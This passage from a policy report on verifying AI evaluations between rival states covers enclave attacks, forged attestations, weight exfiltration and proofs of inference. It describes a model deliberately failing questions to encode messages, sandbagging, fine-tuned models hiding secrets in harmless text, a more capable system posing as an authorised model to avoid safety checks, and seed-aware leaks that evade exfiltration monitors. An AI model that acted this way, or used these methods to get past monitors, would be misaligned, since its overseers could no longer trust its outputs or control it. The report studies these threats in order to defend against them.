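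*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's enclaves, explains that commercial customers trust the hardware's owner not to tamper with it, but don't trust the owner to run the software that manages it honestly, even though the same company usually does both jobs. This makes some sense for a cloud company, because a rogue administrator could misuse software from a desk but would need equipment and time in the server room to attack a chip. A state that hosts the test can order its staff to misuse the software or attack the chip.

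### What the chip makers promise

A typical AI server combines Nvidia GPUs with a main processor from Intel or AMD, so an evaluation depends on the promises of at least two companies. Intel sells two kinds of enclave, SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines (computers simulated in software). AMD's enclaves for virtual machines are called SEV-SNP.

Intel (2025) says its memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers. Integrity protection would detect altered data, and anti-replay protection would detect old data that an attacker had put back. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP".

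Nvidia promises more. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "protection against basic physical attacks" among its goals, including attacks with devices that tap the server's memory, and exclude only "sophisticated physical attacks". *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's enclaves, gives the example of opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, which would probably ruin the chip. But Nvidia relies on the main processor to protect data in the server's main memory, and the makers of those processors exclude physical attacks on that memory. A developer that read only Nvidia's paper could easily believe that the whole server was covered.

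Intel deliberately gave up stronger protection when it moved SGX from PCs to servers. The PC version checked its memory against a tree of stored values to detect tampering. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight but slows the machine down. The server version raised the limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, which would have taken about four more levels, so Intel dropped the tree and chose a lighter form of encryption. The paper warns that this encryption protects secrets only from a physical attacker who sees the encrypted data once, and not from one who watches it change. Intel described this gap four years before anyone published a cheap way to exploit it on servers.

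### Cheap attacks on memory

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard. All three require physical access to the server and control of its system software. The host already has both, though a burglar would struggle to get them. The attacks differ in which chips they affect and what an attacker can obtain.

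| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| Enclaves affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cost of equipment | About $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the attacker gains | Power to read and change enclave memory | Intel attestation key | Intel attestation key, or secrets from inside an AMD enclave |

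Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which uses a device that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. According to the researchers' description in The Hacker News (2025), the device behaves normally while the server starts, and the attacker turns it on later. A check at the start of an evaluation would therefore not reveal it.

WireTap is a passive attack. It uses second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and extracts the key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

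The same group, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, then extended WireTap to newer servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the attack on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5. The attack worked even though the Intel machine had every security update installed.

All three attacks work because the encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled text. Someone who can watch the memory can recognise repeated values and use them to work out secrets.

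Sources differ on how long the TEE.fail attack takes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer whose company builds on enclaves, gives about 15 minutes, while Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes a description of it as a three-minute attack. The difference matters if the thief is a bribed technician with a short gap between patrols, but not if the thief is the host, who has the server for weeks.

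The low cost of the equipment is a clearer warning. An earlier study had put it at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, which is within the budget of an amateur (OC1) on RAND's scale. Inventing the attack took far more skill than an amateur has, but Chuang and colleagues think computer hobbyists could carry it out. Treaty designers who already plan for a state at OC5 therefore have little reason to leave it out.

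AMD's chips fared a little better than Intel's. Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from a program running inside the enclave, but not the key that signs the chip's attestations. An attacker would therefore get that program's secrets but could not forge the chip's attestations. In an evaluation, though, the program inside the enclave would hold the keys that decrypt the weights and the prompts, and a thief would probably target those keys.

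Neither company changed its position. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps such attacks out of scope, and Intel told the researchers that a software update could not fix the memory encryption in current chips. AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail. It had given the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its response to a report from a team that included several of Battering RAM's inventors.

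AMD has made an exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, published in August 2026, describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor, the part of the chip that manages its enclaves. AMD called the attack out of scope but fixed the flaw anyway, probably because an update could do so. It released fixes for its main server processors in late 2025 and for its embedded processors in early 2026. Vendors may therefore fix flaws they consider out of scope, but customers can't count on it.

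A host may not need to open the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, an older AMD processor. Banning interposers and guarding the room would not have stopped this attack, so the parties should also exclude chip models with known flaws of this kind.

### How a stolen key defeats the evaluation

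A cloud company that can extract an attestation key doesn't need the chip maker's help to break the enclave. Trask and colleagues assumed that the two companies would have to collude to break the one in the Gemini pilot.

Suppose the developer's state hosts the test in the running example. Months earlier, the state's engineers extracted the attestation key from a single Intel server in their own laboratory. The host now answers the evaluator from an unprotected machine and uses the stolen key to sign the expected hashes and the evaluator's random number. The evaluator then sends its 10,000 prompts to a machine that the host can read.

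An evaluator can make every check the protocol asks for and still accept a forged report. Intel's verification software confirms that a genuine key signed the report, but it cannot determine who held the key. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail researchers forged a report with nonsensical hashes, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level. An evaluator that compared the hashes would have caught that forgery, but a forger can just as easily fill in the correct ones.

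The evaluator can't rely on the GPU's own attestation. Chuang and colleagues ran the work without any enclave protection and presented a genuine attestation from an uncompromised Nvidia chip in a different computer as if it came from the chip doing the work.

If the evaluator's state is the host, it could use the same forgery to steal the developer's one terabyte of weights. A developer acting as host could also forge the score. After the test, it could deploy a stronger model and forge the signed statements meant to show inspectors that the tested model is running. This would defeat the comparison that Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype to make.

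One compromised chip is enough for all of this. An attestation identifies its signer as a genuine chip, but standard checks don't establish where the chip is or who has it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a remote checker can't tell whether the machine that answers is doing the work itself or relaying the request to another. The host could use a key from a second-hand server that has never been near the test site. Intel could revoke the certificate for a stolen key, but only after somebody discovered which chip it came from, and a careful forger would leave no sign of the theft.

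Destructive attacks are more useful to an attacker who can use the key from any chip. Suppose, for illustration, that opening a chip to extract its key succeeds 5% of the time and ruins the chip whenever it fails. An attacker who needed the key of one particular chip would probably fail, but a state that could use any chip might buy 100 of them and have a 99.4% chance of getting at least one key.

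### Defences when the host is a state

The usual reply to these attacks is that nobody can walk into a well-run data centre and attach a device to a server. Large cloud companies have armed guards, fingerprint or face checks and constant surveillance. Several people would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a live machine and retrieve the data, and any of them might reveal the attack. *Proof of Cloud* adds that a provider caught tampering would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain.

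Both points are reasonable for a commercial test. But when a state hosts the test, the guards work for the suspected attacker, and the people who install the device may be intelligence officers, whose job is to keep such things secret. A cloud company's lost revenue wouldn't deter a government that values the weights at $5 billion, as in the earlier theft calculation, especially since the company would bear most of the loss.

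*Attestable Audit* (2026) acknowledges that low-cost physical attacks make the standard threat model harder to defend, and recommends that a neutral third party provide the machines so that no party with an incentive to cheat has physical access. That is good advice, but a cloud company that seems neutral to two businesses may not seem neutral to two governments if one of them has jurisdiction over it.

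A register of approved machines is more promising because it stops an attacker from using a key stolen from an unknown chip. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that the organisation in charge of a group of servers sign a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. A checker compares that identifier with the one in the attestation, and the check fails if the attacker's key came from a chip that isn't on the register. In Sakurai's prototype, this added only about five milliseconds to ordinary verification on Intel's chips. Intel and AMD have their own versions, though AMD's is intended for cloud companies.

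Under a treaty, a register signed by the host would prove very little, because the host could list a compromised machine. But Sakurai's design lets any organisation issue certificates, so each side could keep its own register and accept only machines that appear on both. The two sides could examine the machines together when they sign, and reset the keys where the chip allows it, in case the old ones were stolen.

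A joint register would narrow the problem from every Intel chip in the world to the few in the test room, but it would not protect those few. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the registered machines, and a hosting state can reach them unless something else prevents it. The state could then attach an interposer to an approved server and steal the key, or read the secrets directly.

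A tamper-evident case could be one defense against physical attacks. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests that an outside body certify the site and use intrusion detection to reveal physical access, and mentions Apple as a company that does this. A seal that reveals tampering afterwards would suit the evaluator better than the developer. If the seal is broken, the evaluator can throw out the score and write new questions, though it can't take back hazardous answers that have leaked. The developer can't take back stolen weights, so it needs a case that erases the keys before anyone reaches the memory.

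Either side would have to examine such a case before and after the test, and the host must not be able to open and reclose it unnoticed. Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing tamper-proof server enclosures among the remaining work.

Human guards can fill some of the gap. If TEE.fail takes 15 minutes, a daily inspection is almost useless against it, so guards from both sides would have to watch the machine continuously. A two-week test would require 42 eight-hour shifts from each side, which would cost little compared with the value of the weights. This works only if the guards can see the machine, its cables and everyone who touches it. Guarding every data centre that later runs the model would be much harder, and those are the places where a developer would forge proof that it had deployed the tested version.

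Better memory encryption would remove the weakness itself. Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory addresses. Intel makes no such claim for attacks that only observe memory, such as TEE.fail, which affects both generations.

Stopping TEE.fail would take encryption that gives a different result each time it encrypts the same data. The PC version of SGX worked this way, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. Sakurai concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is "not realistic as of 2026". Chuang and colleagues call for more research into encryption that is both strong and fast enough for large memories.

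States planning further ahead could fund such a chip and make it a condition of the agreement. They might accept a slowdown that no cloud customer would, since a test machine doesn't need to be fast. The new chip would defeat the interposers of 2025, but a state laboratory could move on to the sophisticated attacks that Nvidia excludes. Changing the encryption also would not protect against a chip maker that already knows the keys.

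No single defence is enough against a hosting state, but some can be combined. A joint register stops the host from using a key taken elsewhere, and a sealed case under joint guard makes the registered machine harder to attack. Both sides would still have to agree on who builds the case and who may approach it.

If they can't, which secret the hardware has to protect depends on who hosts the test. Using the developer's premises is less dangerous in one sense, because the evaluator can replace most of its questions, but the evaluator then has little reason to believe the score. Leaving physical attacks out of scope might still be acceptable for an older model that anyone can nearly match with freely available weights, provided the evaluator keeps hazardous questions out of the test and treats the result as weak evidence.

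### Flaws built into the chip

An interposer is used to attack an unaltered chip after delivery. Someone could also alter the chip during design or manufacture to leave a hidden way in, known as a hardware backdoor. The threat model should list backdoors separately because they involve a different thief and need different defences. The host is best placed to use an interposer, whereas the chip maker, a factory that works for it, or a government that can pressure either could plant a backdoor. Guards and sealed cases don't protect against a backdoor that was already in the chip when it arrived.

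Commercial customers accept this risk. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, they trust that AMD's "manufacturing process did not embed backdoors in the silicon". Nvidia has publicly denied the suspicion, stating in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A Chinese developer about to load its weights onto Nvidia chips can't verify this from a company statement, though it may well be true. The statement also wouldn't rule out a change that somebody made without Nvidia's knowledge.

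A chip maker may not need a backdoor to forge attestations. Johnson and colleagues explain that Intel keeps a copy of each processor's root key and uses it to calculate the key that certifies the chip's attestations. Chuang and colleagues extracted this certification key with their interposer. Servers with several processors generate their own root keys but disclose them to the service that registers the server. Intel holds these keys because it needs them to issue certificates. But a government that obtained them could forge attestations without touching a chip, and even the most thorough inspectors would find nothing wrong with the hardware. A protocol for rival states would need chips whose certification keys the maker never learns, or a way to replace those keys under joint supervision.

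Inspectors could look for backdoors by scanning a chip's circuits and comparing them with the published design, though Baker and colleagues treat this as an open research problem. Even a perfect comparison would reveal only changes made during manufacture, because a chip built from a flawed design would still match it. So they also call for the security features to have openly published and heavily examined designs. Until such chips exist, they suggest attaching separate monitoring devices to existing chips, and warn that insecure chips may need replacing.

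How many chips to scan depends on how many the attacker has altered. If all 1,000 chips in a shipment have the same backdoor, a reliable scan of one will find it, even if the scan destroys the chip. If only one chip is altered, scanning 30 at random gives the inspectors a 3% chance of finding it. In that case, they would do better to choose the test machine at random, because a machine that uses eight of the 1,000 chips has only a 0.8% chance of containing the altered one. The inspectors have to choose the machine themselves and watch the secrets being loaded into it, because an evaluator working remotely could receive an attestation from the altered chip instead.

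## Limiting what leaks through permitted outputs and side channels

Even on a flawless chip in a sealed case, an evaluation has to release a result, and a thief can hide stolen data in the output that carries it. The evaluator may obtain the model's weights, or enough of its answers to imitate it. The developer, or a host working with it, may obtain the prompts. A limit on outgoing data that stops theft of the weights may barely slow theft of the prompts, because the weights are 50,000 times larger.

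### One limit for secrets of very different sizes

If the host lets one gigabyte of data leave the site each day, the terabyte of weights in the running example would take 1,000 days to get out, while the 20 megabytes of prompts would take about half an hour.

Stolen weights are likely to keep most of their value for only a few months, far less than the 1,000 days the theft would take. A thief could halve that time by compressing each parameter from eight bits to four, which would somewhat reduce the model's performance, but 500 days is still too slow to be much use. To make stealing the prompts take 1,000 days as well, the host would have to cut the limit to 20 kilobytes a day. That allows about five 1,000-token answers a day, so releasing answers to all 10,000 prompts would take more than five years.

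Scher and Thiergart favour a physical version of this kind of limit, though for a different purpose. They would let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only very slowly with anything outside the group. The outside connection could carry text answers, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips share when they train a model across several sites. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology and wouldn't require inspectors to see any code. The slow connection would also slow theft of the weights, but not of the prompts, which are text and would pass through as easily as the answers.

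Leaking the much smaller decryption key can also expose the weights. The developer sends the weights encrypted, and the key is typically 256 bits, or 32 bytes. A host that keeps a copy of the encrypted file needs only the key, which could leave under the one-gigabyte limit in about three milliseconds. The enclave should therefore erase the key as soon as it has loaded the weights, before any output leaves.

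### Scores, marks and transcripts

How much a thief could smuggle out depends on how detailed the results are. The figures below assume 1,000-token answers and rigged software that fills the whole output with stolen data.

| What leaves the machine | Size | Share of the weights it could carry | Share of the prompts it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | Under 2 bytes | Practically none | Practically none |
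| 10,000 pass-or-fail marks | 1.25 kilobytes | About 1,250 of the trillion parameters | Part of one prompt, or a few prompts if compressed |
| 10,000 full answers | 40 megabytes | 0.004% | All of them |

None of these outputs is large enough to carry the weights, but the marks could carry 39 decryption keys. A single score can carry about 13 bits, so a thief would need 20 separate tests to get one key out through scores.

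Full answers also reveal the prompts, even if the model doesn't deliberately leak them, because an answer usually shows what the question was. A developer that received all 10,000 answers could probably reconstruct many of the questions well enough to train on them. The answers should therefore go only to the evaluator, if they leave at all. Even giving the developer the marks is risky, because its model could deliberately fail certain questions to encode a message.

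Reporting a score for each category is a reasonable compromise. If the evaluator divides its prompts into 20 categories of 500, the 20 scores hold about 180 bits, which is less than one key. They would still show that a model is strong at, say, finding software flaws and weak at exploiting them.

### Copying a model from honest answers

An evaluator can also learn about a model without rigging anything. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the ordinary paid interface for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

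The final layer multiplies a list of internal numbers by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. A vocabulary may contain tens of thousands of tokens, but the internal list in the smaller of the two models had only 1,024 numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently. An attacker who collects somewhat more than 1,024 sets of scores can work out the length of the list and then calculate the matrix, apart from differences that don't affect the model's output.

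If the model in the running example had an internal list of 10,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, this layer would contain 2 billion parameters, or 0.2% of the model. A thief couldn't run the model with this layer alone, but would learn part of its design. The attack also needs token probabilities, or settings that let the attacker infer them, so releasing only text makes it much harder. Later that year, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) listed only isolated components that researchers had stolen from language models, including this layer and the procedure for choosing the next token.

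Since then, the main dispute has been over copying a model's behavior through distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker "student" model to imitate answers collected from a strong "teacher" model. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had collected over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories of distilling its models. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

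Several of these campaigns sought Claude's written reasoning, which is valuable training material. Anthropic withholds the raw reasoning and returns a coded reference to it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. An evaluator could try the same, so a protocol shouldn't release any coded output that the model can later expand.

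The American and Chinese governments disagree about distillation. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six companies of making distillation the core of their development strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation was a common practice and that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

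In a November report, Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives concluded that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities taken from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) says that distillation could make US restrictions on chip sales less effective. Sources quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) see the American crackdown as a threat to Chinese developers.

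Most of these accusations come from a competitor or a rival government, and outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation contributed to any one model. But Anthropic can count the exchanges on its own service, and the ministry defended distillation in its statement without disputing any particular figure. An AI agreement would have to specify whether the evaluator may train on the answers it receives, since the two governments disagree about whether this is theft.

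One evaluation would give the evaluator far fewer answers than these campaigns collected. The smallest campaign that Anthropic described in February, DeepSeek's, involved over 150,000 exchanges, more than 15 times the 10,000 in the running example. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns used, but doesn't say how many fewer. Ten attempts at each prompt, repeated in ten evaluations, would yield a million exchanges, which seems enough to worry about. The answers could also be unusually valuable if the model is unreleased, because an evaluator would have access that ordinary distillers lack. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which isn't available to the general public.

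Defences against distillation can spoil the test. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, but an evaluator looking for sandbagging would want the original reasoning. The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Thousands of systematic prompts from a foreign evaluator could easily look like distillation, and altering the answers would make the score wrong. The two sides should agree to switch off such defences for the test and use the attestation to confirm that they are off.

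### Checking answers for hidden weights

A compromised server can also hide stolen data in answers that read normally. At many points a model could plausibly continue with either of two words, such as "big" or "large". A thief who controls the server can choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. Hiding a message in innocent-looking material is called steganography.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed a way to catch it. A model normally picks each token using random numbers that a computer generates from a starting value, called a seed. If a trusted machine has the same model, prompt and seed, it should pick the same tokens. The check works as follows:

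1. The server's operator logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate trusted machine runs the model on a random sample of them. It can process a whole answer in one pass, which takes much less computing than writing the answer again.
3. At each position, the machine estimates how likely an honest server was to choose the token that it sent.
4. Security staff investigate answers with too many unlikely tokens.

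The match is never perfect, because chips round sums slightly differently depending on the order they add the numbers in. In the experiments, this left the next token uncertain at about 2% of positions. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to hide the data at those positions.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four openly available models with up to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real user prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. They counted the tokens the check would accept at each position and calculated the most information any attacker could hide in that choice. For the largest model, this maximum was less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry, so theft would take at least 200 times as long. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a busy service would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper's abstract gives a false alarm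 rate of 1%, but its list of results gives 0.01%.

A follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), tested the method as an alarm that goes off at the first token the original rules class as dangerous. The alarm went off on every stream of honest answers and missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed. This was only one way to use the method, because the original paper had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens.

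Their own detector adds up evidence across whole answers. It starts with a value of 1, raises it when an answer contains more suspicious mismatches than honest serving would explain, and lowers it otherwise. It raises an alarm at 200, a threshold they chose to keep the chance of any false alarm below 1% however long the monitoring lasts. It caught every attack by a thief without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms on honest answers.

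A thief who knows the seed can hide data only where rounding errors would normally cause a mismatch. On one 30-billion-parameter model, such an attack leaked 0.03 bits per token and went undetected in all 250 test answers. At that rate, nine answers of 1,000 tokens could carry a decryption key. If the attack stayed hidden for the whole running example, 10 million tokens of answers could carry about 38 kilobytes, or 19 prompts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such slow leaks can still expose small secrets.

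This check suits an evaluation better than a commercial service because no customer is waiting, so the trusted machine can check every answer before any leaves. But the trusted machine needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves a second target. Rivals may also find it as hard to agree on a trusted checking machine as on a trusted test machine.

The check also can't catch a model that its developer has trained to leak. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes how a fine-tuned model can take secrets from its prompts and hide them in harmless-looking text. Rerunning the model with the same seed would reproduce the hidden message, so the outputs would match. The evaluator could look for signs of this training in the model's internals, but it would need deeper access and probably an honest version of the model for comparison. It is simpler to keep the model's answers from the developer,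 which includes not publishing them.

### Side channels

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker can't use side channels such as timing or power use. That assumption is hard to defend when the suspect owns the building. Encryption hides the contents of a message or a memory chip, but a computer still takes time, draws power and gives off heat as it works.

| Signal | What it may reveal | Who could observe it |
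|---|---|---|
| Response time | Length of an answer, or how long the model reasoned | Anyone who can see when outputs leave |
| Size of encrypted messages | Length of prompts and answers | Anyone watching the network |
| Power use | When the chips are busy, and how hard they are working | The host |
| Use of shared memory | Which parts of a program are running, and sometimes keys | Other software on the same machine |
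| Radio emissions and sound | Patterns in the calculations, and sometimes keys | Someone near the machine with the right equipment |

Most accidental signals reveal patterns rather than readable text, but deliberate ones are more dangerous. Suppose the developer's code makes the chips work hard for one second to send a 1 and pauses them for one second to send a 0, while the host reads the electricity meter. This sends 86,400 bits a day, or about five prompts, and would leak about 75 over a two-week test. A decryption key would take just over four minutes to send, but the full weights would take about 250,000 years. The allow-list in the Gemini pilot keeps hidden code off the network, but it wouldn't prevent this because it doesn't control how hard the chips work.

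The two sides can block some of these signals by giving the test its own machine, making every message the same length and releasing results only at fixed times. They can also run dummy calculations to keep power use steady, or put a battery between the machine and the host's supply. These measures use time and electricity but don't make the score less accurate. It is hard to know when they are enough, because RAND's experts disagreed about how much states can learn from side channels.

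### What output limits cost the test

A cap on total output is safer than a daily limit, because a thief can get around a daily limit by taking a little each day. With a cap of one megabyte for the whole test, the evaluator could take away 250 of the 10,000 answers. But if ten answers showed a dangerous ability, a random sample of 250 would have only a 22% chance of including any of them.

Coarse results make mistakes harder to find. A score of 37 out of 200 may mean that the model lacks the skill, refused to try, or gave correct answers that faulty grading code rejected. OpenAI found the flaws in its programming benchmark by examining individual tasks, and a total score would not have revealed them. Releasing only a score also requires all grading to happen on site. Human graders could read the answers there and leave with a short agreed report, though they might remember a few of the model's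 best ideas.

Delaying the release of detailed answers protects the developer's lead, because after six months newer models are available and the answers may be of little use for distillation. But the evaluator would also have to wait six months to find evidence of sandbagging, and by then the model might be in wide use. Delay also doesn't reduce the risk from leaked hazardous information, which may stay dangerous for decades.

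If the evaluator uses each prompt only once, a developer that steals it after the test can't use it to cheat on future ones, though the theft could still expose hazardous content. The evaluator could split its 10,000 prompts into 20 tests of 500, but each score would be less precise. For a model that answers half the prompts correctly, the margin of error (at 95% confidence) would rise from about 1 percentage point to 4.4. It would also be harder to tell whether a new model is better than the last one or just got easier prompts. Repeating a few prompts would help with the comparison, but the evaluator would have to assume that the developer might know them.

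Destroying the machine's memory stops the host from searching it for leftover data after the test. Working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but storage drives keep theirs, so both sides could watch a technician shred the drives. But if either side later disputes the score, nobody can examine the original records or check the grading. They could keep the sealed machine under joint guard for a 30-day dispute period before destroying it, but that would give the host another 30 days to break in.

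## Using cryptographic proofs in place of trusted hardware

A state that hosts a test can open the server, and a state that controls the chip maker can forge an attestation. Cryptographic proofs avoid both problems because they don't depend on a special chip. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers, runs the evaluator's prompts there, and returns each answer with a mathematical proof of which model produced it. The evaluator can check the proof on an ordinary computer. This protects the weights well, but it lets the developer read the prompts.

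### Committing to a model and proving its answers

Suppose Alice and Bob want to play rock, paper, scissors by text message, but whoever sends first will lose. Alice hashes the word "rock" together with a long random number and sends Bob the hash. Bob replies "scissors". Alice then reveals her word and number, and Bob checks that they give the hash she sent.

The hash is a commitment. It hides Alice's choice, because Bob can't recover her word from it, and it binds her to that choice, because she can't find another word and number with the same hash. Without the random number, Bob could hash all three words and see which one matched.

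A developer can commit to its weights in the same way before it sees any prompts. Unlike Alice, who opened her commitment at the end, the developer never wants to open its own, so it needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim about a secret is true without revealing the secret.

For example, Alice can prove to Bob, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical pens have different colours. Bob holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. He shows them again, and Alice says whether he swapped. They repeat this 20 times. If the pens were the same colour, Alice could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. Bob is convinced, but he still doesn't know which pen is which colour.

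The developer claims that the committed weights produce a particular answer to a particular prompt. Computing that answer takes billions of multiplications and additions, which the evaluator can't repeat without the weights. The proof system instead turns the calculation into equations and tests them at random points. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if a dishonest developer claims the wrong line, a check at a point chosen at random from billions will almost certainly reveal the error. Similar checks work on the more complicated curves that represent a model's calculations.

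A hash of everything the developer has claimed so far can also supply each random choice in place of Bob's coin tosses. The developer then can't pick convenient points, and the proof becomes a file that anyone can check later. A short proof of this kind is called a zkSNARK.

### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference, on 2 November 2026. The company's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that cryptographic proofs of inference could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

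The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters that anyone can download. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters (about 17 billion) for each token. The cost of a proof depends on that smaller number. The software also feeds the weights through the chip in pieces, so one H100 is enough. Pogorelec and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, give these figures:

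| Step | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once per model, for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second for 24 requests at once, or 17 for a single request |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, with no GPU |
| GPU time compared with ordinary use | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

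FlashProve is a large improvement on earlier work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that researchers had proved this model's output only once before FlashProve, and that 1,000 tokens took them 14.3 hours.

An overhead of 70 to 95 times would be too expensive for a service with millions of users, but an evaluation needs far less computation. If each of the 10,000 prompts in the running example totalled 1,000 tokens with its answer, one H100 could produce all the proofs in about 25 hours at Maverick's speed. A trillion-parameter model would probably take longer, but a developer could use more chips.

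The bigger obstacle is that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, so a 500-token prompt leaves room for an answer of about 520. A model working on a computer-intrusion problem may read and write many times that limit as it tries out its tools, which rules FlashProve out for the 200 problems in the example agreement. According to *FlashProve* (Blanco, 2026), the system also works only on mixture-of-experts models. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

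The length limit may not last. The company Attestable announced a rival system in August 2026 and reports a limit of 16,000 tokens. However, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

The proofs would also be large, at about 188 gigabytes for the whole test. A site that releases one gigabyte a day would need 188 days to release them. The evaluator could instead bring an ordinary computer to the developer's site, check the proofs there and leave the computer behind.

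### What the proof leaves unprotected

With a system like FlashProve, the evaluator never receives a copy of the weights, even an encrypted one, and the two sides don't need a host they both trust. The evaluator also gets evidence of the model's identity that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty.

The prompts have no such protection. The developer's computers process them in readable form, so the developer can copy all 10,000 and train its next model on them. It can't retrain the current model in response if it had to commit to the weights before the prompts arrived. Such a test should not include hazardous questions.

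A developer can cheat in other ways with a valid proof. If it wants a low score, it could run every prompt 50 times with different random seeds and submit the worst answer. To prevent this, the two sides should fix the seeds after the developer has committed to the weights, and the proof has to cover how the model used the seeds. A proof also doesn't reveal sandbagging, since the proofs for a deliberately weakened model are just as valid.

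Proofs look more useful after the test, for checking that the deployed model is the one that was tested. Blanco reports that Anthropic also considers the stranger possibility that a more capable AI system could run in place of the authorised model and pose as it to avoid safety checks.

Proving every answer would take too much computation, but proving a sample may be enough. The developer could commit to each answer when sending it, and an inspector could later pick one in 1,000 for proof. Proving those answers would add roughly 7% to 9% to the GPU time. If a different model had written 1% of the answers, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers.

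The inspector has to wait until the answers have gone out before choosing which ones the developer must prove. Otherwise, the developer could use the tested model for those answers and a stronger one for the rest. But checking a proof requires the question and the answer, so the inspector would read some users' conversations. A state might accept that for a public chatbot, but would be unlikely to accept it for its military's use of the model.

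### Computing on encrypted or divided data

Two other techniques could hide the prompts as well as the weights. In fully homomorphic encryption, the evaluator encrypts its prompts and the developer runs the model on them without decrypting anything. This works because adding or multiplying encrypted numbers gives the encrypted sum or product. The model's answer is also encrypted, and only the evaluator can read it.

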